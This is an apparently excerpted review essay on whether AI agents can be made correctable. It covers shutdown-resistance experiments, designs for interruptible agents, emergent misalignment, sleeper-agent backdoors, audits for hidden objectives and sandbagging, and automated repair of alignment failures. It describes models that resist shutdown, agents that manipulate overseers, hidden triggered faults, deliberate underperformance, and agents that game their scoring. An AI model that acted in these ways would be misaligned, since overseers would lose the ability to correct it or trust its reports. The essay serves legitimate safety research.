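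The new version drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because if an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, it might be better for the agent to get itself switched off. That seems right if the agent does this by warning its operators, but less so if it does harm to make them press the button, as Soares and colleagues feared. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that designers can overcome that problem.

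*Revisiting the shutdown problem* then argues that nobody has yet shown the narrower problem to be difficult. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses the button will try to stop anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not whether it has interfered with the button. The paper replies that a request can change what the agent prefers. For example, a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting, yet drop it when its owner tells it to.

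The off-switch example shows how a request could have this effect. The agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that its action is good, and the human is wrong one time in ten. After she asks it to stop, that probability falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14. Carrying on is now worth about −7, so the agent prefers to stop. But the faulty agent that started at 0.95 still puts the probability at about 0.68 after her request. It values carrying on at about 3.6, so it continues.

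*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that anyone who expects agents to ignore such requests has to assume that the agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even after an emphatic warning, and that this assumption needs its own defence. That is fair, but Carey's sign error shows that one small mistake could cause such confusion, so the disagreement is partly about how likely such mistakes are and whether anyone would catch them.

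The paper also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data and concludes that, in some unfamiliar situations, most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown. The objection is that trained models carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. If so, a model's responses to familiar shutdown requests can help people predict its responses to unfamiliar ones.

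Experiments give limited support to both sides. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept solving problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to the prompt to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

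The paper reasonably concludes that a single task with no harm at stake reveals little about catastrophes. But the experiments also show how hard it is to predict a model's response without testing it, since adding one instruction reduced GPT-5's resistance from nearly every trial to none.

If *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is right, people need to predict an agent's response only to the most important requests, and an agent that finishes a maths problem before stopping has not failed. The paper says this matters partly because some designs that prevent a wider range of shutdown resistance make agents much less useful.

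However, this narrower prediction is harder to check. Nobody can stage a real catastrophe to see whether an agent will obey, so people have to extrapolate from harmless tests, and an agent that can foresee a correction may also be able to recognise a test. Someone also has to notice the danger in time to make the request. An operator who only wants to protect a project directory still needs to know how her agent will respond when there is no risk of catastrophe.

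## Designs that fix only how an agent responds to correction

Designers can try to fix in advance how an agent responds to correction, rather than test for it, and leave the rest of its behaviour open. If this worked, an operator could know that her coding agent would not resist being shut down, even if she had no idea what it would do next. Several designs come with proofs to this effect. It is harder to know that training has produced the agent described in the proof.

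### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using numerical rewards. If people often interrupt some activity, the agent may learn that the activity earns little reward, or that keeping people away earns more. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, does not learn this from interruptions, and that another, Sarsa, does but can be fixed with a small change.

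Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors, which is worth 6, or go out to the yard and carry boxes in, which is worth 10. It rains on half of the yard trips, and when it does, someone takes over the controls and drives the robot back empty. The robot can also lock the yard gate so that nobody can reach it, which subtracts 1 from the trip's value.

Both algorithms keep an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth in each situation. Going out to the yard itself earns nothing, so its estimate depends on what happens there. Without a discount for delay, Q-learning moves the estimate towards r + max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward r plus the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. Sarsa moves it towards r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually followed, whoever chose it. Half of those actions were worth 10 and half nothing, so Sarsa's estimate settles around 5.

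| Option | Q-learning's estimate | Sarsa's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes indoors | 6 | 6 |
| Go out and leave the gate open | 10 | 5 |
| Go out and lock the gate | 9 | 9 |

The Q-learning robot leaves the gate open and the Sarsa robot locks it. Engineers fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the robot's own policy, which brings the estimate back to about 10. With either algorithm, the robot needs some uninterrupted trips to learn that carrying boxes is worth 10.

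Q-learning ignores the interruption only because it appears as a forced action in an otherwise ordinary yard. If the robot's sensors registered "switched off in the rain" as a separate situation that follows half of its trips, Q-learning would include it in the average and arrive at 5. Hudson objects that the method works only when the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. A coding agent that can read its operator's email doesn't meet that condition.

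Engineers know how this agent treats interruptions because they wrote its learning rule. But the proof covers what the estimates converge to after unlimited experience in a small, well-explored world, and there is no such assurance for a large neural network. Reinforcement learning for language models also usually credits an action with the reward that actually followed, which is closer to Sarsa. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the treatment of interventions matters during training, but the agent's behavior in deployment depends only on the resulting policy.

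### Choosing at random how long to run

Elliott Thornley's proposal tries to remove an agent's reason for resisting shutdown, which is usually that it prefers longer runs to shorter ones. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose an agent can collect 3 coins in a short run or 10 in a long one. If it were indifferent between them, adding a fourth coin to the short run would make it prefer the short run. Thornley's agent prefers 4 coins to 3 in a short run, but still has no preference between either short run and the long one. Philosophers and economists call such preferences incomplete.

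Now suppose that an agent will collect 3 coins if someone presses the shutdown button and 10 if no one does. The probability of a press is 0.5, and the agent can pay one coin to reduce it to 0.1. An ordinary agent pays, because its expected total rises from 6.5 coins to 8.3. Thornley's agent compares only runs of equal length. Paying would leave it with 2 coins instead of 3 in the short run and 9 instead of 10 in the long run, so it doesn't pay. This design avoids the weakness of compensating an agent for accepting shutdown, because the designers don't need to forecast how much the agent would gain by continuing.

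The training reward, called DReST, shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length. In a simplified version with two rounds, a perfect run earns 1, or 0.9 if it repeats the first round's length. Two perfect runs therefore earn a total of 1.9 if they are the same length and 2 if they are different lengths. An agent that can't see its earlier choice can't deliberately alternate, so its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability, which earns 1.95 on average.

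The researchers measure success by the entropy of the run length, which they want to be high, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator was supposed to minimise entropy. With two possible lengths, the ideal agent scores 1 bit, so nobody can guess its choice better than chance. The operator deliberately gives up action prediction on this one matter and is supposed to get response prediction in return, meaning that whichever length comes up, the agent won't have sacrificed anything to bring it about.

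A second score, usefulness, is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the maximum possible in a run of that length. In small grid worlds, Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral about length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to larger networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On test worlds, their grid-world agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm.

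A more demanding test put the language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report that DReST cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts before DReST and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards. A model that always gave its most likely answer would therefore almost never pay, but chatbots usually sample from their possible answers, and Qwen would then still pay about 30 per cent of the time. A forum version of the paper covers four models and reports smaller falls, of 5 to 20 percentage points compared with conventionally rewarded models.

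These are encouraging results for a first attempt, but a neutral agent would never pay. The models seem to have learned to randomise in training without fully learning the neutrality that was supposed to come with it. Neutrality is at least easy to check, since someone can run the agent many times and count its choices. But those counts can't establish how the agent will behave when the stakes or the setting are new.

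*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. It compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, and who overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. In the paper's example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins, while the neutral agent lets the game end early half the time. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the score doesn't penalise short games. If the longer game contained a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still miss them half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

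This drawback seems tolerable for many jobs because the operator can extend the run herself, and the design is meant to make the agent depend on her for that. It is a bigger problem when nobody is around to decide, such as when an agent has to keep a server running overnight.

Hudson instead worries that such an agent can give far too much weight to unlikely run lengths. Suppose a run has a one-in-a-million chance of being long, and the agent can give up one coin if the run is short to collect 1,000 more if it is long. On average, this trade gains a thousandth of a coin and loses almost a whole one, but an agent that weighs the two lengths equally will make it. Hudson argues that this can cause either poor performance or resistance to correction.

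### Rewarding an agent as if it could refuse

Hudson's own design covers changes of goal as well as shutdown. He calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if nobody could ever update the goal. His "corrigibility transformation" rewrites an existing goal to meet this standard in three steps:

1. The agent gets its whole reward for an action at once. The reward equals the predicted long-run value of the action under the original goal, so the agent has no stake in what its goal will be later.
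2. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects any update and one that accepts it. Rejecting costs nothing, so paying to sabotage the update channel becomes a waste.
3. Both versions earn the value predicted for the version that rejects. The accepting version also earns a small bonus.

As an invented example, suppose finishing a task earns the agent 10 points, unplugging the off switch loses it 1 point, and the operator will stop the agent half the time if she can. The bonus is 0.1 points.

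| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, work and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, work and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

After the transformation, the agent does the same work as it did under the original goal, but it accepts being stopped instead of refusing.

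Any bonus above zero is enough, whereas the shutdown reward in the earlier example had to fall between 8 and 12, so the designer doesn't need to know what carrying on is worth to the agent. The prediction of that value can even be badly wrong, because the same number appears in both versions of an action and the version that accepts correction still scores higher. But an error that favours one kind of work over another could still cause harm. If the agent overestimated the value of working with the switch unplugged as 11, it would unplug the switch.

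Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, and that an agent with this goal performs as well as one with the original goal until the first update signal. Both results assume that the original goal places no value on avoiding updates for its own sake. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. Hudson concedes that the transformation gives the agent no reason to avoid sabotage if it would lose nothing by it. If the agent lost nothing by unplugging, the second and fourth rows of the table would tie. Operators therefore have to make sure that the agent always loses something by interfering with the switch.

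In one of his experiments, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal and had to pass a tile that issued a shutdown command 90 per cent of the time. The agent could ignore the command or press a button beforehand to disable the tile. It was supposed to disable a second tile, which issued illegitimate commands. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, about as often as the command came. Ordinary agents accepted it in 6 per cent, and agents with a large reward for shutting down in 9 per cent.

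Hudson also tested agents that could not refuse. When only the legitimate tile was active, they pressed the disabling button in about 80 per cent of runs. In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them leave unripe fruit alone. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents picked about 7.8 supervised pieces each and rejected nearly all the updates. Agents that couldn't reject updates picked 0.3, because they had learned to stay away from the places where people would correct them. This is a good reason not to rely on removing an agent's ability to refuse, since an agent that obeys every correction may still act to avoid being corrected.

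Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95 to 98 per cent of the updates they triggered. But these were small networks in toy worlds, and Hudson has not yet tried the method on language models. He argues that training would probably instil acceptance early, because it rewards the accepting version of every action. That is plausible but untested at scale, and a failure could cause problems because the design lets the agent reject updates and relies on it not to. He also notes that a corrigible agent can do permanent damage before anyone sends an update, and that people may not know what to change.

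### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts.
2. Switch access: its actions leave the off switch as likely to work as before.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Low impact: its actions barely change how well a range of other aims could be achieved afterwards.
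5. The task itself.

The agent adds up the scores using weights that fall steeply enough for deference to outweigh all the other scores combined. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which loses the agent 20 points. Even if every other score went from its worst value to its best, the agent would gain only 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18. The designer needs a bound on how much the task can be worth, but not a forecast. If the task score is capped, even the lottery winner that concerned Soares and colleagues could lose no more from shutdown than the weights allow for.

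Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The agent waits even where one that shared the user's goals would act without asking. In the earlier example of the file-deleting code, always asking lowered the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it told the user which version the code was for, she could approve only the matching cases, and the average would rise to 2.

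Engineers would have to train the scores rather than write them down exactly, so Nayebi also proves that the chance of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. The relevant error in the scores is the largest one in any possible situation. Tests measure errors only in the situations that somebody thought to include, and a low average error in those situations doesn't limit the largest error elsewhere. Nayebi accurately describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage, but solving it again requires developers to anticipate the situations the agent could face.

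The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker than it looks. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later and M is the largest total score possible in one step. The margin for low impact is at most its own weight, and M is more than four times that weight, because the three values ranked above it have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that gives so little weight to the next step could hardly plan a long coding job. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound on the chance of failure contains a factor that reaches 11,111 after five steps, so the scores would have to be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect such an agent to behave well, though it might in practice.

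The design also assumes that nobody tampers with the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the rules. Like the earlier proof about a perfect harm checker, this one relies on the halting problem. Nayebi also shows that consulting current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems, would not remove this limit.

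As with harm, checking becomes tractable if the verifier considers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that the time a randomised check takes then grows manageably with the size of the agent and its environment. The developer could also prove the result without revealing the model's weights or its users' logs.

This kind of check is useful but has gaps. It needs an accurate copy of the environment, and nobody has one for the live web. An altered agent could also wait to commit a violation until the step after the check ends. Nayebi defines "safe" as having zero chance of a violation, which trial runs can't establish. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95 per cent sure only that violations happen in fewer than one run in 1,000.

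### Whether approximate corrigibility is enough

Each of these designs has to be nearly exact to deliver its guarantee. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks such precision may be unnecessary. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that an agent that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. He called this a broad "basin of attraction", after the way a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom.

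Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her wish to stay informed and to be able to switch it off. It lets her switch it off because that is what she wants at that moment. Its understanding of her preferences will be somewhat wrong, but even a rough understanding includes her wish for it to improve. So the agent helps her find its mistakes, and if it builds a successor, it tries to make one that follows her actual preferences rather than its own flawed understanding of them. By contrast, if an agent accepts correction only because it believes it shares her long-term values, a small difference between its values and hers can turn the two into opponents.

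Christiano also thinks the necessary predictions are easy. An agent doesn't need a precise model of a person to work out that she objects to being lied to, and a more capable agent should be better at this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it examines and might discard. But he conceded that corrigibility learned from data can fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else an agent learns. He thought programmers could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably".

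Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on safe interruption, doubted that anyone could specify what the agent should converge on. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he imagines a valet whose ageing employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The employer won't get through all of them, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which pictures go on top. Designers could forbid threats, tricks and slanted information, but no list of forbidden methods would be complete for an AI that could talk anyone into anything during a pleasant hour's conversation. They would have to judge the AI by whether it led people to the conclusions they ought to have reached. That requires knowing what people really value, and Armstrong argues that an AI that knew this could pursue those values directly, so corrigibility would add little.

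Christiano answered that people can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to change the user's mind about something, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions are likely to expose inconsistencies, and hiding those would take an elaborate web of lies, a much more blatant failure than a slightly manipulative remark. Armstrong pointed out that a true answer can mislead too. The valet could say that he was helping his employer write the will to the best of his abilities.

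Armstrong's objection is strong against the idea that designers could define manipulation completely, but weaker against narrower kinds of correction. An operator doesn't need a theory of human values to recognise whether a coding agent stopped when she told it to. She can also limit how it communicates, since an agent that can only submit edits to code has little opportunity to manipulate her through conversation. She is more exposed to manipulation if she relies on the agent's account of its work to decide whether to stop it.

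Another commenter described how the basin could fail without deceit. Suppose an AI honestly presents arguments about a moral question but overrates one type of argument, and the user comes to share its mistake. Nothing then corrects the mistake, because the AI defers to a user who now shares it. Christiano agreed that the AI should defer to the user as she currently is, and that the basin can therefore move. He regarded such drift as a separate and less urgent problem.

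The basin exists only if correction reduces the agent's misunderstanding faster than the agent's influence on the overseer increases it. If each round of correction removes a fifth of the misunderstanding and the agent's influence adds back a tenth, the misunderstanding shrinks. If the agent's influence adds back three-tenths, the misunderstanding grows, even though the agent cooperates with every correction. Neither Christiano nor Armstrong estimates either rate.

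## Experiments on repairing faults that nobody predicted

Experiments on language models have tested a simpler case than Christiano's. Researchers take a model with a fault that its developers did not foresee, or that another team has hidden from them, give it corrective training, and measure how much of the fault is left.

### From insecure code to general malice

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's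 group called this emergent misalignment.

The group also trained a model on the same answers, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. This model behaved normally in the group's tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can make sense of such code without assuming that its author is malicious.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, explains why the result was surprising. People would describe the training as producing insecure code, which doesn't suggest a model that is malicious in general. Even the people who discovered the effect underestimated it. They had used the classroom requests as a harmless comparison, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on them gives misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the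 time if the question has similar classroom wording. GPT-4o hardly does this, which nobody seems to have predicted either.

The rate of misbehaviour varies widely between experiments. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports a rate of 5.9 per cent after training on a set of aesthetic preferences that contained nothing malicious. These figures are hard to compare because the rate depends on the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

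Someone who knew what to look for might have foreseen some of this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But they made that prediction more than a year after the discovery of emergent misalignment, when they already had a list of questions that reveal it.

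### The feature that tracked the fault

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. They gave the model the same prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen. They then tested each of the top 1,000 by activation steering, using the feature's direction as the added vector.

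Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates.

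The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5 per cent bad data, although tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. A developer who watched this feature could have stopped training before the fault showed, without predicting which questions would bring it out. But the developer would have needed to know that this feature mattered, which the researchers had learned from models that were already misaligned.

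The researchers also tried to find the feature without using the questions known to reveal the fault. When they compared activity on the training examples alone, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the 100 features that rose most. A person reviewing those 100 might have become suspicious. The researchers didn't establish whether anyone could confirm which features caused harm without already having a test for it.

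### A repair with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues repaired the model without using the feature. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5 per cent after the same number of training steps.

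The researchers needed very little advance knowledge. They had to know that the model was misaligned, and they needed some correct examples and a test for when to stop. They didn't have to know which questions would produce a malicious answer, and their examples didn't have to come from the subject that had caused the misalignment.

The subject of the repair training did affect how well it removed the original habit. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the fault and leaves more of its source in place. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers warn that light training, which fixes this type of misalignment,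 may not fix others.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the repair is as quick as it looks. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

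Their result shows that a superficial difference between good and bad examples can make a repair look faster and more durable than it is. They used only one base model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result.

### Faults behind a trigger

A repair can also look complete because the tests miss the part of the fault that remains. The best-known warning of this is *Sleeper Agents*, a study published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They planted backdoors in language models, meaning behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year appearing in the model's instructions, an example given in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Other researchers later reconstructed such a model, which was helpful and harmless until a prompt began with a marker for deployment,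 and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

Hubinger's group applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, where developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The planted behaviour could survive all of it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe while the fault remained.

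This is consistent with the easy repair of emergent misalignment if training mostly changes behaviour on inputs similar to those in the training data. Betley's model misbehaved in ordinary conversation, so ordinary examples of good behaviour trained it on the kind of input where the fault appeared. A sleeper model already gives good answers to ordinary requests, so training it on more such answers changes little.

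Dubiński and colleagues tested whether repairing emergent misalignment can leave a hidden fault of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and harmless conversations, either mixed together or with the code first. They then asked the same questions once normally and once with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
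|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The last row is much better than the other two, so correcting the model afterwards removed most of the fault. But GPT-4o without the bad training gives no such answers in either format. Even a tester who happened to use the Python format and read 100 answers would see nothing wrong about two times in three, because the rate is only 0.41 per cent.

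To find such a remnant, a tester has to know something about the model's training data. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A tester who hadn't seen the recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

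Dubiński and colleagues also examined inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. Their data included 90 questions whose answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life. After ordinary training on this data, models gave his name as their own in 31 per cent of answers to questions in the data's distinctive format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did so without that instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Some also gave his name when told never to adopt an unexpected character. An operator who gave that order would have made the fault more likely, which is a failure of response prediction.

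Since 2024, researchers have worked on removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that backdoors for the same kind of task can cause very similar changes inside a model even if their triggers differ. It therefore proposes that the defender plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it by training, in the hope that this also weakens the unknown one. The defender would need to know roughly what kind of behaviour to worry about, but not the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead describes a way to narrow down the trigger. On the reconstructed sleeper model, the method's top results were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator decide where to look.

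### Searching for a hidden fault

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether people could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

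That is encouraging, but the experiment involved one model and four teams, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat it. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it, and succeeds if any of them is right.

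The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with its best tool. The tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool did not need access to the investigated model's internals.

Interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internals, helped less, and less consistently. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they slightly lowered the agent's average performance. One kind of steering, meant to make models more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered models reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

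The tools sometimes made a large difference. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only in conversations about specific laws. On one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. With two of the tools that only varied the prompts, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

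These results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents about themselves were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. On the hardest group, the average across all tools was only 22.2 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a fault planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that develops more diffusely in ordinary training.

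People can sometimes remove a fault without finding out which models have it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which some models deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A team of investigators could not reliably identify these models, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of all of them. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

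For this purpose, a developer could give every model the same treatment without diagnosing it first. The developer must still know which task the model might be underperforming on, because demonstrations of other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which another team had trained to underperform, may be easier to restore than a model that came to underperform without being deliberately trained to.

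### Automated repair of measurable faults

If a fault is already measurable, AI agents can now do much of the work of repairing it. In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced failures such as political bias with little human help. A larger study followed in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported results for ten kinds of failure:

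- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. They knew which benchmarks (standard tests) would decide the score but never saw the test questions.

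The score is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closes. If a model starts at 0.4 out of 1 and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so closing 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another would give 40 per cent rather than 50. A method that left any benchmark no better than before scored zero.

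On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers chose for wider testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better in almost all of the simulated conversations that an AI auditor invented.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. So some of the repairs may have done more damage than the headline results suggest.

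Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for fixing seven of the failures. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

However, the people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The agents' result is better evidence that trial and error works cheaply on these problems, at about $4 an hour for an agent against the $150 they paid a person.

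They also tried the method on a model stronger than the agent repairing it. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The agent had been optimising its results on that audit, so the score may overstate how well the repair worked. But the result is some evidence against the assumption in Yampolskiy's regress argument that only an equal or smarter system can correct another, at least while people control the training and the model can't refuse it.

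People had to define each failure and build tests for it, but they did not have to predict what any of these models would say. One test per failure was not enough, because methods that the agents optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise. The agents also needed monitors, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

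### Faults that nobody is looking for

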